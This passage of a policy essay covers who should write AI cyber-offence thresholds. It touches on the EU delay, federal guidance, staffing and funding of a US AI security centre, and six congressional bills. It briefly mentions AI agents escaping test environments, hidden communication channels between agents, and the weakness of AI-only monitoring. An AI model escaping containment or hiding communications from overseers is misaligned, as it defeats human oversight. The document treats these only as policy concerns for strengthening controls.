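Late standards were a major cause of the delay, but not the only one. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it also cited late guidance and said that some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Companies had been lobbying for a delay, and the proposal was part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. A company could legally have complied without the standards, but it would have had to work out for itself what the law required and would not have been presumed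 compliant.

More Commission staff might not have helped much, because outside experts, many of them from industry, write these standards. If a duty can't start until the standard is ready, companies that dislike the duty have an incentive to slow the drafting. A cyber law could avoid this by setting a simple temporary threshold that applies until the full standard is finished.

Executive Order 14409, at the other extreme, set a 60-day deadline. That is enough time to choose from existing tests, but it leaves very little for validation.

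Agencies that have no standard tend to publish advice. On 16 October 2026, about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, CISA, the NSA and the centre issued joint guidance on keeping AI agents inside their test environments. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

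The agencies advise developers to use outside monitoring tools, search for hidden channels between agents, and work with independent auditors. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Earlier that month, METR's president had told Congress that leading developers were doing almost exactly that. The advice is therefore useful, but it is voluntary.

The guidance also encourages each developer to write a "shut down" policy on when to take a model or test offline. The government chose the subject of the policy but left companies to decide what triggers a shutdown. SB 53 divides responsibility the same way, but it also has penalties.

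Governments can also get tests from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a private company, produced a chemistry benchmark to help agencies judge risk. A similar arrangement for cyber could save the centre months of work, though the centre would still need its own specialists to check the tasks. Scale also sells data to AI developers, so somebody independent should choose the pass mark.

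### Finding the people and the money

Kratsios told the July hearing that government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also cites slow hiring as an obstacle, along with divestment rules that can force officials to sell their investments. It recommends a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts and a part-time reserve for the Tech Force, a federal programme that brings technologists into government for limited periods.

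Horizon has launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in federal offices quickly. A June presidential memorandum also orders a reserve of vetted outside AI experts whom agencies can call on.

Short placements suit testing better than writing standards. A fellow who arrives in March could be running evaluations by April, but revising a threshold every few months requires someone who remembers why it was last set at "three in ten". Many suitable people will come from the companies that the standard would cover, or hope to work there afterwards. Ruling all of them out would make the shortage much worse. A better rule might let them design and run tests but keep them out of decisions on the pass mark.

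The proposals for the centre's funding vary widely:

| Source of the figure | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| The House bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million |
| An amendment to the House bill, later withdrawn | $100 million |

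The House bill would authorise less than the president requested, and the request itself predates Mythos Preview. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the existing figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, but then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he did so because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources point to a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorise as the reason. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap may matter as much as the money, since a larger budget is of limited use if the centre can't hire the people it needs.

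IFP suggests that NIST could move money from its other laboratories, or that Congress could create a foundation through which companies and charities support its work. Donations from developers would be a poor way to pay for a cyber threshold, though IFP wants public money to fund the centre's core work.

Using federally funded research centres as assessors, as proposed, would add specialists faster than ordinary hiring. The centres could validate a standard well, but an official would still have to approve and update it.

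### A letter and six bills

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes an October 2026 letter from Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force. Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat, and Rounds is the Republican who chairs the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity. According to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026), they asked for federal safety standards and more rigorous tests of models, including whether a model can escape its test environment.

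The letter is more significant because it has support from both parties, but it is not binding. A week earlier, Cantwell had set out six principles for legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a response to catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards written by the government rather than AI companies.

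Six proposals in Congress would assign at least part of the job of writing the standard. Two narrower bills, H.R. 9363 in the House and S. 3952 in the Senate, would establish the centre in law. The Great American AI Act, a draft, would have the centre license private auditors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the three strongest proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

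| Proposal | Who would probably write a cyber threshold | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The centre | Nothing new, since its work would stay voluntary |
| S. 3952 | The centre | Nothing new, since the standards would be voluntary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The centre or the auditors it licenses | Hire a licensed auditor, but not follow its advice |
| FRONTIER Act | The new regulator | Meet no binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a model |
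| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The new regulator | Accept government evaluators inside the company |

The MONITOR Act would make a threshold most urgent, because officials can't approve or refuse models consistently without deciding what is too dangerous. The two narrower bills would do the most to keep an expert team together, but a developer could ignore the result.

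None of these proposals is likely to produce a threshold soon. Congress ends its current session on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if a new Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. A cyber test chosen today would probably have saturated long before then, so the regulator would need specialists from its first day.

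### How much risk to accept

More specialists would improve the test, but they can't determine by themselves how much risk is acceptable. For example, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so it would meet a threshold of one completion but not three.

Technical staff can work out what each rule would miss. The one-completion rule would catch most models with a true success rate of 10%, while the three-completion rule would catch only about 7% of them. Staff can also estimate how many defenders would lose a useful tool under each rule. But choosing between the rules means deciding how many extra attacks on hospitals or town councils to accept in order to keep that tool widely available, and an expert in browser exploits has no special authority on that question.

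Government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national safety standards, according to the Associated Press. Congress gave their agency the power to set those standards. CAISI has researchers but no such power. It could publish two or three possible thresholds for cyber offence with the likely effects of each, and Congress or an official who answers to Congress could choose one and explain why.

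Without enough specialists, politicians would have to make the same choice with less information and would probably adopt a number that a developer suggested.
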